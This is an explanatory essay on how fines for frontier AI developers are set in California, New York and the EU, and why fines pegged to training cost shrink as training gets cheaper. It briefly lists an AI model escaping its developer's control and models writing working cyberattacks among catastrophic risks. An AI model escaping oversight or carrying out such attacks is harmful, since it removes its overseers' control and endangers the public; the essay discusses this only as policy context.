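# Setting penalties for AI developers when training gets cheaper and the possible harms are catastrophic

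## What are fines on AI developers based on?

The penalty base is the quantity used to set a fine, such as a fixed sum, a share of the offender's sales, the profit from breaking the rule, or the harm that followed. In 2024 and 2025, legislators in California and New York wrote bills with a base specific to artificial intelligence, the cost of the computing power used to train the developer's AI models. California's governor vetoed the first bill, and New York's legislators replaced the percentages of that cost in the second with fixed sums before passing it. Both states now cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, while the European Union bases fines on a share of the developer's worldwide sales.

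The laws concern rare and very large disasters. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill that became California's present law, defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An AI model might cause such harm by giving expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A fine meant to prevent such an event has to influence companies that will probably never cause one, and the damage could exceed what any company owns.

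### Training a model and pricing it

An AI model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called weights, together with rules for combining them. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers run a passage of text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this over trillions of words. Later rounds adjust the weights further using selected examples (fine-tuning) or rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning).

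Engineers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. The American bills set the threshold for a "frontier model", the kind they regulate, at 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

Illustrative figures give a rough cost for training that uses 10^26 operations. Suppose a specialised chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then the training takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, which is roughly three months of work for 30,000 chips. If renting each chip from a cloud company costs $2 an hour, the total is about $139 million. Halving the rent or doubling the speed halves that total, so a fine pegged to it shrinks as training gets cheaper.

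Below, "training cost" means this market price of computing power, which the bills also call "compute cost". It excludes salaries, data and the expense of running the finished model for customers. Many developers own their chips and pay no rent, so legislators specified average cloud prices as a common measure.

These bills have used training cost to decide which developers the law covers, exempting those below a certain cost or FLOP count. They have also used it to decide how much a violator can owe, and training cost is a penalty base only in this second use. New York kept using training cost to decide who was covered for a while after it stopped basing penalties on it.

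### Fines, damages and court orders

A fine, which American statutes call a civil penalty, goes to the state. The authorities can usually collect it without showing that anyone was hurt. Compensation goes to the victims and depends on what they lost. Besides compensation, a court may award punitive damages to punish the wrongdoer and deter others. An injunction is an order to do something, such as withdraw a model, or to stop doing something.

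Compensation also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than required. If a developer ran every test a reasonable company would run and its model still helped someone build a weapon, the developer would owe compensation only under strict liability.

Nobody can know in advance whether a particular developer will cause a disaster or get caught breaking a rule, so economists work with expected values, which are amounts multiplied by their probabilities. If a company that breaks a rule has a one-in-four chance of paying a $100 million fine, its expected penalty is $25 million, which it would weigh against what it gains by breaking the rule.

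The example developer is an invented company, with illustrative figures, used here to compare penalty bases in dollars. It has trained one frontier model at a cost of $1 billion. Its turnover (yearly sales) is $20 billion, and its reachable assets, the most that courts and regulators could ever collect from it, are $50 billion. It gains $500 million by skipping care, which includes releasing a model sooner than it should. Skipping care raises the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, which adds $1 billion a year in expected harm, twice what the developer gains. The detection probability, the chance that the authorities find, prove and punish the violation, is 25%.

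### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, include a way to shut it down and write a detailed safety protocol. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

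The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lets the state's attorney general sue for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for any later violation. The cost is calculated from average cloud prices at the time of training. The example developer could be fined up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. A developer whose model just crossed the Act's $100 million threshold could be fined up to $10 million for a first violation.

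But the percentages applied only where the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Summaries of the bill often leave out this condition. In the California Legislature's print of 3 July 2024, the same percentages applied to any violation, and the harm condition instead limited a court's power to order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model. By the end of August, legislators had moved the condition from these orders to the fine.

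The difference matters for prevention. Under the July wording, a developer that never wrote a safety protocol risked a fine from the day it began training. The final wording exposed that developer only to a court order and legal fees, unless harm occurred or a threat was imminent. The percentage fine had become close to a penalty for harm, capped according to training cost.

Besides the fine, the attorney general could seek damages, punitive damages and an injunction in the same lawsuit. Developers were held to a negligence standard of "reasonable care". In applying it, a court could consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models. Contract terms that shifted liability to customers were void. If affiliated companies had arranged their corporate structure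 to escape liability, a court could hold them all responsible. Operators of large computing clusters, and auditors, faced fixed fines of $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, up to $10 million for a series of related violations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to its scope in the passages of his veto message reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill didn't consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. On penalties, he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable." The veto also ended the bill's proposal to tie fines to training cost, but Newsom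 did not object to that method of setting fines in the reproduced passages.

### New York's RAISE Act: from percentages to fixed sums

Six months later State Senator Andrew Gounardes proposed the same base for fines in New York. His bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), halved California's rates but applied them more broadly, to the total training cost of all the developer's frontier models. The maximum fine was 5% of that total for a first violation and 15% for a later one.

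For the example developer, which has one model, the caps come to an illustrative $50 million and $150 million. If it had trained two models at the same cost, 5% of the total would equal SB 1047's 10% of one model's cost, and with three models it would be higher. The base could only grow, because each new frontier model added its cost to the total.

New York's clause also applied whether or not harm had occurred. A developer was liable for the percentage-based fine as soon as it failed to write a protocol, skipped the yearly audit or released a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. On this point it was the stricter bill, regardless of how the rates compare. But the attorney general could seek only the fine and an injunction, not damages. The bill set a separate penalty for retaliating against whistleblowers of up to $10,000 per employee, payable to the employee.

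One problem was that the developer supplied the figure that capped its own fine. The fine was a percentage of training cost "as reported by the large developer", and the definition relied on whoever did the training to assess that cost reasonably. The developer had to send the attorney general an updated total with its audit report every year. Knowingly making false statements was also a violation, but a company can choose the lower of two defensible estimates without lying.

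The bill that both houses passed no longer set fines as a percentage of training costs. The New York State Senate's amended print caps fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, "determined based on severity of the violation". The amendments also removed the yearly audit and, with it, the duty to report the training costs used in the old formula.

The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. The fixed sums raised the maximum fine for those that had spent less than $200 million and lowered it for those that had spent more, because $10 million and $30 million are 5% and 15% of $200 million. The example developer's cap fell from an illustrative $50 million to $10 million.

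This version still used training cost to define a frontier model, which had to cost more than $100 million to train. But legislators narrowed the definition to computing power "used in the final training run", so experiments and abandoned runs no longer counted. An advantage of the flat fine was that a dispute over what belongs in a training run could affect whether the law applied but not how much a violator owed.

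### California's SB 53

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill based on the recommendations of a group of experts Newsom had convened after the veto. It required developers to publish their safety plans for managing catastrophic risk and to follow them, but let developers decide what the plans contained.

The fine began as a blank. The version of 8 July had an empty space where the amount should be, with a second empty space for willful or reckless violations. A week later the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis filled it with tiers. The amount depended on whether the developer knew it was breaking the law and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe:

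- With neither, as when a developer publishes a report late by mistake, the maximum was $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to put things right and pay nothing.
- With one of the two, it was $100,000.
- With both, it was $1 million the first time and $10 million after that.

In September, just before the final votes, amendments replaced the tiers with a single cap of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. The committee's September analysis lists this cut in the maximum penalty "from $10 million to $1 million" among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". It calls the result much more lenient than SB 1047.

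That description is accurate for the highest fine but leaves out the changes to the lower ones. The maximum fell only for a developer that knowingly created a serious danger for at least the second time. It stayed at $1 million for a first such violation and rose tenfold for an unknowing violation that created a danger. For a harmless late report it rose a hundredfold, though a court that gave weight to severity would set a fine far below that maximum.

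The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, wrote that $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive and would punish good-faith mistakes "rather than deterring real harm". They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any fine. The complaint has some merit, because a single cap covered everything from a missed deadline to a concealed danger, and the July tiers had distinguished better between violations. But a correction period would only have eased the treatment of minor faults, and would have left the maximum fine for the most dangerous conduct at a level suited to paperwork errors.

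Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the bill. It told the committee that, without such a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Wiener described the fine at a hearing as "a penalty of $1 million per violation", according to CalMatters' transcript, but $1 million is the maximum. The California Legislature's summary of the final bill describes a penalty that "does not exceed" that amount.

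Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a client note from the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 53 as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation, taking effect on 1 January 2026. *California's SB 53*, a comparison of the two bills by the policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, contrasts the $1 million cap with SB 1047's "steep penalties tied to compute cost". SB 1047's maximum fine would have been ten times SB 53's for a model that cost $100 million, and a hundred times for the example developer, whose figures are illustrative.

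The law still uses money to determine which developers it covers, but the measure is now revenue. SB 53's main duties and its fines apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The trade associations objected to any revenue threshold and cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. The governor's experts had also warned against judging developers by their size. They thought the amount of training computation might be the most attractive of the cost-type measures, because alternatives such as monetary cost are hard to calibrate across developers. They were discussing which companies to regulate, but calculating a fine from the dollar cost of training would have raised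 the same difficulty.

### New York follows California

New York's original maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million never took effect. An amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the whole article with one that closely follows SB 53, including its thresholds of 50 people and $500 million in revenue. This time the maximum fine fell for all developers, and it is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 5% of training cost for a developer that has spent $20 million, which is far less than any developer covered by the original bill had spent.

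What a developer can be fined for changed as well, and this may matter more than the amounts. The version that passed in 2025 prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition has disappeared. A large developer now faces a fine if it

- fails to publish or send in a required document,
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance,
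- fails to report a safety incident, or
- fails to follow its own safety framework.

California's list is nearly the same. A developer could write an undemanding framework, describe it honestly, follow it fully and release a dangerous model without breaking any of these rules. New York's legislators seem to have known that disclosure is not enough, since they wrote in the bill that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the penalty clause sets no fine for failing to take that care.

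New York also has a small daily charge of $1,000 for large developers that operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, or that leave false information in one uncorrected. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported in November that developers could now register, ahead of a deadline of 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

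Illinois has joined them with SB 315, which starts in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three states and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If he is right, the small fines make more sense. A penalty for not publishing a document doesn't have to be on the scale of a catastrophe, but its size becomes a problem when the statute has no other penalty.

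### Turnover and days

The European Union ties its maximum fine to the company's turnover. Article 101 of its AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For the example developer, the maximum would be $600 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its main duties, withholds information or refuses the Commission access to a model, and it doesn't have to prove harm. It must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted when setting the amount.

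A bill in the US Congress from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would base fines on time, at $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation would reach SB 53's cap after four days and total about $91 million after a full year.

For the same first violation, the example developer could owe at most $1 million under California or New York law and $600 million under EU law. The two abandoned formulas based on training cost would have capped its fine at an illustrative $50 million and $100 million.

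| Law | Penalty base | Maximum amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Training cost of the model, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | 10%; 30% for later violations | Vetoed 29 September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, as introduced | Training cost of all the developer's frontier models, as the developer reports it | 5%; 15% for later violations | Dropped before passage |
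| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Fixed sum | $10 million; $30 million for later violations | Repealed before taking effect |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Fixed sum | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 53, July 2025 amendments | Fixed sum, by knowledge and danger | $10,000 to $10 million | Dropped before passage |
| California SB 53, as enacted | Fixed sum | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
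| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Worldwide annual turnover | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Schatz-Warner bill | Fixed sum for each day | $250,000 per violation per day | Bill in the US Congress |

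## What happens to a fine pegged to training cost as training gets cheaper?

If a fine is pegged to training cost, the maximum rises for the leading companies, because they spend more on each generation of models. A company that matches last year's best model spends less than the leader did, so its maximum fine is smaller even though its model could do the same harm. After a year or two, such a model probably costs too little to fall under either bill, and the maximum fine drops to zero.

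### The formula

The maximum fine is the product of three numbers:

*maximum fine = percentage × FLOP used in training × price per FLOP*

Legislators choose the percentage, the developer chooses how much computation to use, and the market for chips determines the price.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) convert FLOP into dollars as in the earlier illustrative calculation, but use ranges for the uncertain inputs. For Nvidia's H800 chip they take a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, a utilisation (the share of that peak the chip reaches in practice) of 15% to 35% for the main part of training, and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With those inputs, 10^26 operations cost $120 million to $560 million, and SB 1047's maximum penalty of 10% of that cost would be $12 million to $56 million.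 The developer knows its own utilisation, but a regulator estimating the cost from outside would have to guess, and could be wrong by a factor of more than four.

### The largest models

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, although most of that gain came in a burst after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Dividing five by 1.49 implies that training cost grows about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold growth that Epoch AI reports. Cheaper chips have therefore offset only part of the growth in computation.

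If the example developer kept up with this trend, its newest model would cost $3.5 billion after one year and about $12 billion after two. Over those two years, SB 1047's 10% fine would rise from an illustrative $100 million to $1.2 billion.

The true growth may be slower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database of models up to July 2026. By then the record was hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Costs therefore roughly doubled each year, a rate that would take the example developer's fine to $400 million after two years. Developers seldom publish their costs, and the database has estimates for only some models, so either figure could be far off.

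Costs can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes, because it concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. SB 1047's formula would probably have set a lower maximum fine for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

### Matching an older model

Training a model to a fixed level of ability has been getting cheaper. Part of the drop comes from cheaper chips. The rest comes from algorithmic efficiency, which means that better methods and data let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Older estimates put the efficiency gain at about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of twofold to sixfold, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic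 progress (v2)*.

Efficiency gains of 3 times a year and chip gains of 1.49 times a year combine to about 4.5 times a year. The table applies that rate to a rival that wants to match the example developer's $1 billion model, and applies Epoch AI's growth rate to the leading developers. All the figures are illustrative.

| Years later | Cost of a leading model | 10% fine | Cost of matching the original model | 10% fine |
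|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1 | $3.5 billion | $350 million | $224 million | $22 million |
| 2 | $12 billion | $1.2 billion | $50 million | None, as the model costs less than $100 million |

The maximum fine for the original model stays at $100 million because SB 1047 based it on prices at the time of training. After two years, two equally dangerous models could be in use, one subject to a fine of up to $100 million and the other to no fine.

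More recent estimates of the rate at which algorithms become more efficient are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. At ten times a year, the rival's training cost would fall below $100 million after about ten months and reach $67 million after a year. Falling below $100 million would take about six months at fifty times a year, or just over two years at two times.

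The range is so wide because researchers have few models to compare. One method is to find models that reach the same score and see how much less computation the later ones used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this method and found yearly gains of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about ten, but describes the method as quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reached its figure by giving subjective weights to different levels of ability. Comparing a single pair of models can produce absurd results. Ho mentions that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the computation, which would imply a gain of more than 200 million times a year.

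The gain may also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern design with an older one in small experiments. According to Ho's summary, the modern design was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating this pattern to 10^23 operations implies a gain of about 2.2 times a year, far below Ho's best guess. But the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and the experiments did not test improvements in data, which Ho thinks account for much of the progress.

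The cost of matching an older model falls in all of these estimates. They disagree about whether a rival's fine pegged to that cost would shrink to almost nothing within months or over a few years.

### The $100 million threshold

When legislators were debating SB 1047, its two tests for coverage, 10^26 training operations and $100 million in training cost, applied to roughly the same models. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted in July that training with 10^26 operations cost about $100 million and that no existing model had used that many. As chips get cheaper, a model can pass the computation test without passing the cost test. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year, $100 million would buy about 2.2 × 10^26 operations after two years, so a model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt because it cost less than $100 million.

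AGORA's archived text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) has a state agency revising the computation threshold every year from 2027 to keep up with the technology. The agency could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold, which would have risen with inflation. Regulators could not have brought a $50 million model under the law even if they had concluded it was dangerous.

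New York's original bill was somewhat harder to escape, because coverage depended on the developer's total spending on frontier models. The example developer would have stayed covered after training a second, cheaper model, but a newcomer whose only model cost $50 million would not have been covered.

California's present law and the New York State Senate's amended text dropped the cost test, so cheaper chips no longer take a model out of coverage, but more efficient training still can. At the price worked out earlier, $139 million per 10^26 operations, the illustrative $1 billion model would have used about 7 × 10^26 operations. If efficiency tripled each year, a rival could match that model two years later with about 0.8 × 10^26 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold.

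### Rents rose in 2026

The bills priced computation at average cloud rents, which can rise even as chips provide more computation per dollar. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand for running AI models had outgrown the supply of chips, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before late summer.

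In the earlier illustrative calculation, 10^26 operations took 69 million chip-hours, which cost $118 million at $1.70 an hour and $163 million at $2.35. A fine of 10% of training cost would have risen from about $12 million to $16 million in five months, for reasons unrelated to the model's dangers. If the hourly price had dropped below $1.44, the model would no longer have been covered.

A shortage like this delays the fall in a rival's fine but doesn't prevent it. If the rent per operation stopped falling but efficiency still tripled each year, matching the $1 billion model would cost $111 million after two years, just above the threshold. A single 38% jump in rents would keep the rival covered three or four months longer.

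It is also unclear which rental price should be used to calculate training cost. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two series cover different kinds of rental, so both may be accurate. The same 69 million chip-hours would cost $190 million at the first price and $245 million at the second.

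According to SemiAnalysis, most rental business is done under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more, and buyers don't necessarily pay posted prices. The large AI companies often sign for four or five years. Prices for different chips have also diverged. Sarı found in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median posted rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Some of this may reflect changes in which chips providers listed. Neither bill specified the type of chip or the length of the contract, so a developer and an attorney general could each have found a reasonable average that suited them.

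### What training cost leaves out

Most of the computing that goes into a new model happens before its final training run. Developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The proportion was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published their accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

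SB 1047 counted the computing power "used to train the covered model", and a developer would have argued that this excluded experiments. On that reading, a fine of 10% of the cost of all OpenAI's final training runs would have come to about 1% of the company's spending on research computing. Training cost also leaves out salaries, which made up 29% to 49% of development costs for the models in Epoch AI's 2024 study *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*.

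Developers also spend heavily to run finished models for customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*. The example developer's $100 million fine would equal about one day of that spending.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a larger one, lets a developer benefit from computation that someone else paid for. Ho describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the computation. At that ratio, distilling the illustrative $1 billion model would cost a rival $30 million. Ho suspects that distillation plays a smaller part in the most advanced models, but companies attempt it on a large scale. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

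The New York State Senate's original print included a clause meant to deal with this, which counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself, however little it cost. But the developer still had to have spent more than $100 million in total, so the clause would not have covered a small company distilling a competitor's model.

Training cost also excludes the computation a model uses when answering questions. Many recent models reason at length before answering, and they do better with more computation. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that scores on a test of difficult science questions improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held constant. Some of the progress came from paying more for each answer, and a fine based on training cost doesn't include that spending. A developer could train a smaller model,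 let it reason for longer and face a lower maximum fine for similar abilities.

Using a model at a fixed level of ability also gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives roughly the same range. At the faster rate, an attack that needs $50,000 of computation today would need $500 in two years.

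### Does the danger follow the cost?

A shrinking fine would matter less if cheaper models were also safer. The best recent evidence concerns cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks, and it reported that two models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances since its testing began in 2023. Both are closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and change it.

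AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far through a simulated attack on a company network as Claude Opus 4.5 had, at an estimated $46 per attempt compared with $85 for Opus. AISI warns that its results don't extend to other dangers, such as biological weapons, and that open models may not repeat the April advances as quickly.

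Other measurements give similar or longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch AI also found that the gap across all abilities has averaged four months since January. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The figure from private tests may be more reliable, since developers can train their models to do well on tests they have seen.

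Even ten months is a short time for a legislature to act. The models that catch up may also be harder to control, because once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model or monitor how people use it, and users can often remove the safeguards. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

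Suppose a rival matches the example developer's model after six months. If training costs fall by a factor of about 4.5 a year, the lower of the two combined rates used above, the rival would spend roughly $470 million and face a maximum fine of $47 million. At the higher rate, a factor of about 15 a year, it would spend roughly $260 million and face a maximum fine of $26 million. The original developer's maximum fine was $100 million.

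Some real companies may spend far less. Denain and Wu's figures imply that Z.ai spent around $27 million in total on final training runs over about a year, for models released up to September 2025. Its later models may well have cost more, but at that level of spending it would have owed no fine under either bill.

High cost doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue in *Beyond FLOPs* that thresholds based on computation will always include some low-risk models and miss some high-risk ones. They also worry that a developer might stop training just below the threshold and release a more error-prone model. They are writing about which models to regulate, but the objection is stronger for fines. If a model helped cause a billion-dollar disaster, its developer's maximum fine would be $10 million if the model was just above the threshold and $100 million if it cost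 ten times as much.

### The case for using training cost

The peg does have advantages. The maximum fine rises as developers invest more, without legislators having to keep amending the law. A fixed maximum of $1 million would stay the same while the cost of the largest models multiplies. At any one time, the most expensive models also tend to be among the most capable. The leading developers are usually the first to create a new danger, before anyone has had time to prepare defences. AISI treats the months before open-weight models catch up as preparation time for defenders. This is a good reason to put the highest fines on the leaders, but it doesn't justify a fine of zero for those who follow.

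Large training runs are also hard to hide, because they occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out enough computing power to train a covered model to identify the customer, record how it paid and log its access. They would have had to keep these records for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request. The records could have exposed a developer that understated its costs. They would have been less useful against developers with their own data centres, which have no outside supplier's records to compare with their own.

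The $100 million threshold protects small firms and most university researchers from fines they couldn't afford. It is also a clear rule. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn object to counting computation, but they accept that developers need to know in advance whether a law applies to them, and they think a test with many qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty.

Legislators could fix some of the other problems. They could write a price per FLOP into the law, so that rents and cheaper chips didn't change the fine. They could also count experiments, which would have made OpenAI's 2024 base about ten times larger, and remove the $100 million minimum. The fine would still shrink, because an equally capable model needs less computation each year. With a fixed price and no minimum, the illustrative $100 million fine for matching the example developer's model would fall after two years to about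 $11 million if efficiency tripled annually, or to $1 million if it grew tenfold annually, which is Ho's best guess.

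## How large must a penalty be to make a developer take care?

Whether a $100 million fine would change a developer's behaviour depends on how much the developer gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to have to pay the fine. Economists have a standard method for calculating how large a fine must be, and it doesn't use the cost of training a model.

### Weighing the gain against the fine

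Modern work on the subject starts from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect it to leave them better off than anything else they could do with their time and money. Costs and benefits are then enough to explain what offenders do, without assuming unusual motives. Legislators can therefore reduce offences by raising either the punishment or the chance of conviction.

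A company that cares only about average outcomes, which economists call risk-neutral, breaks a rule if

*gain from negligence > detection probability × fine*

In this example, the developer gains $500 million by skipping care and has a 25% chance of having to pay a penalty. SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million, or $25 million in expectation, leaving the developer $475 million ahead on average. Better detection alone would not have made this penalty a deterrent, since a developer certain to pay it would still have kept $400 million.

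Raising a fine costs the state less than catching more offenders, which takes investigators, lawyers and courts. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, compare a $4,000 fine at a 25% chance of detection with a $10,000 fine at a 10% chance. The expected fine is $1,000 in both cases, but the larger fine needs less policing. Carried far enough, this argument favours very large fines that few offenders ever pay, limited only by what the offender owns. If the example developer's chance of detection were 1%, the fine would have to exceed the $50 billion that courts and regulators could collect from it.

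The more a company likes risk, the larger the fine needed to deter it. Becker cites studies of seven felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the sentence. In the model, that pattern means offenders like risk. Evidence about burglars and car thieves may not apply to company executives, but if executives also give little weight to unlikely penalties, the fines calculated below are too low.

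### Is the care worth what it costs?

A fine should force a developer to take only the care that is worth taking. American lawyers usually test this with a formula that Judge Hand (1947) set out for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, some barges moored in New York Harbor broke loose after a tug's crew adjusted their lines, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody knew it was leaking. Hand ruled that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and had to bear a third of the losses from the sinking.

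Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if B < PL. For the comparison to work, P has to be the part of the risk that the precaution would remove, because some risk usually remains however careful people are.

For the example developer, B is $500 million and PL is the $1 billion of extra expected harm, so the developer is negligent if it skips care. But if care reduced the yearly risk by only 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, it would prevent $250 million of expected harm at a cost of $500 million, and the developer would not be negligent under the same formula. Harbour owners could learn from experience how often barges break loose, but nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes, so experts could disagree about the reduction in risk by more than a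 factor of four.

### Matching the harm or exceeding the gain

Once care is worth taking, there are two ways to choose the fine. One makes the developer bear the harm it risks:

*fine = expected harm ÷ detection probability*

Dividing the harm by the probability of detection makes up for the times when the offender escapes. Polinsky and Shavell trace this rule to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. They would also add the state's cost of imposing the fine, since the offence causes that expense too. In a private lawsuit, the extra payment is called punitive damages. If a company has a 25% chance of being held liable for $1 billion of harm, it should pay $1 billion in compensation and $3 billion in punitive damages when it is held liable. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts should ordinarily award such damages only when the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping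 liability.

The other target is lower. If the law sets a standard of care and developers that meet it pay nothing, the fine only has to make a violation unprofitable:

*fine > gain from negligence ÷ detection probability*

Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $700 precaution that would prevent $1,000 of harm. At a 25% chance of detection, the fine would have to be $4,000 for the expected fine to equal the harm, but anything above $2,800 would persuade people to take the precaution, because the expected fine would then exceed $700. Higher fines would have no further effect, because people can avoid them by complying.

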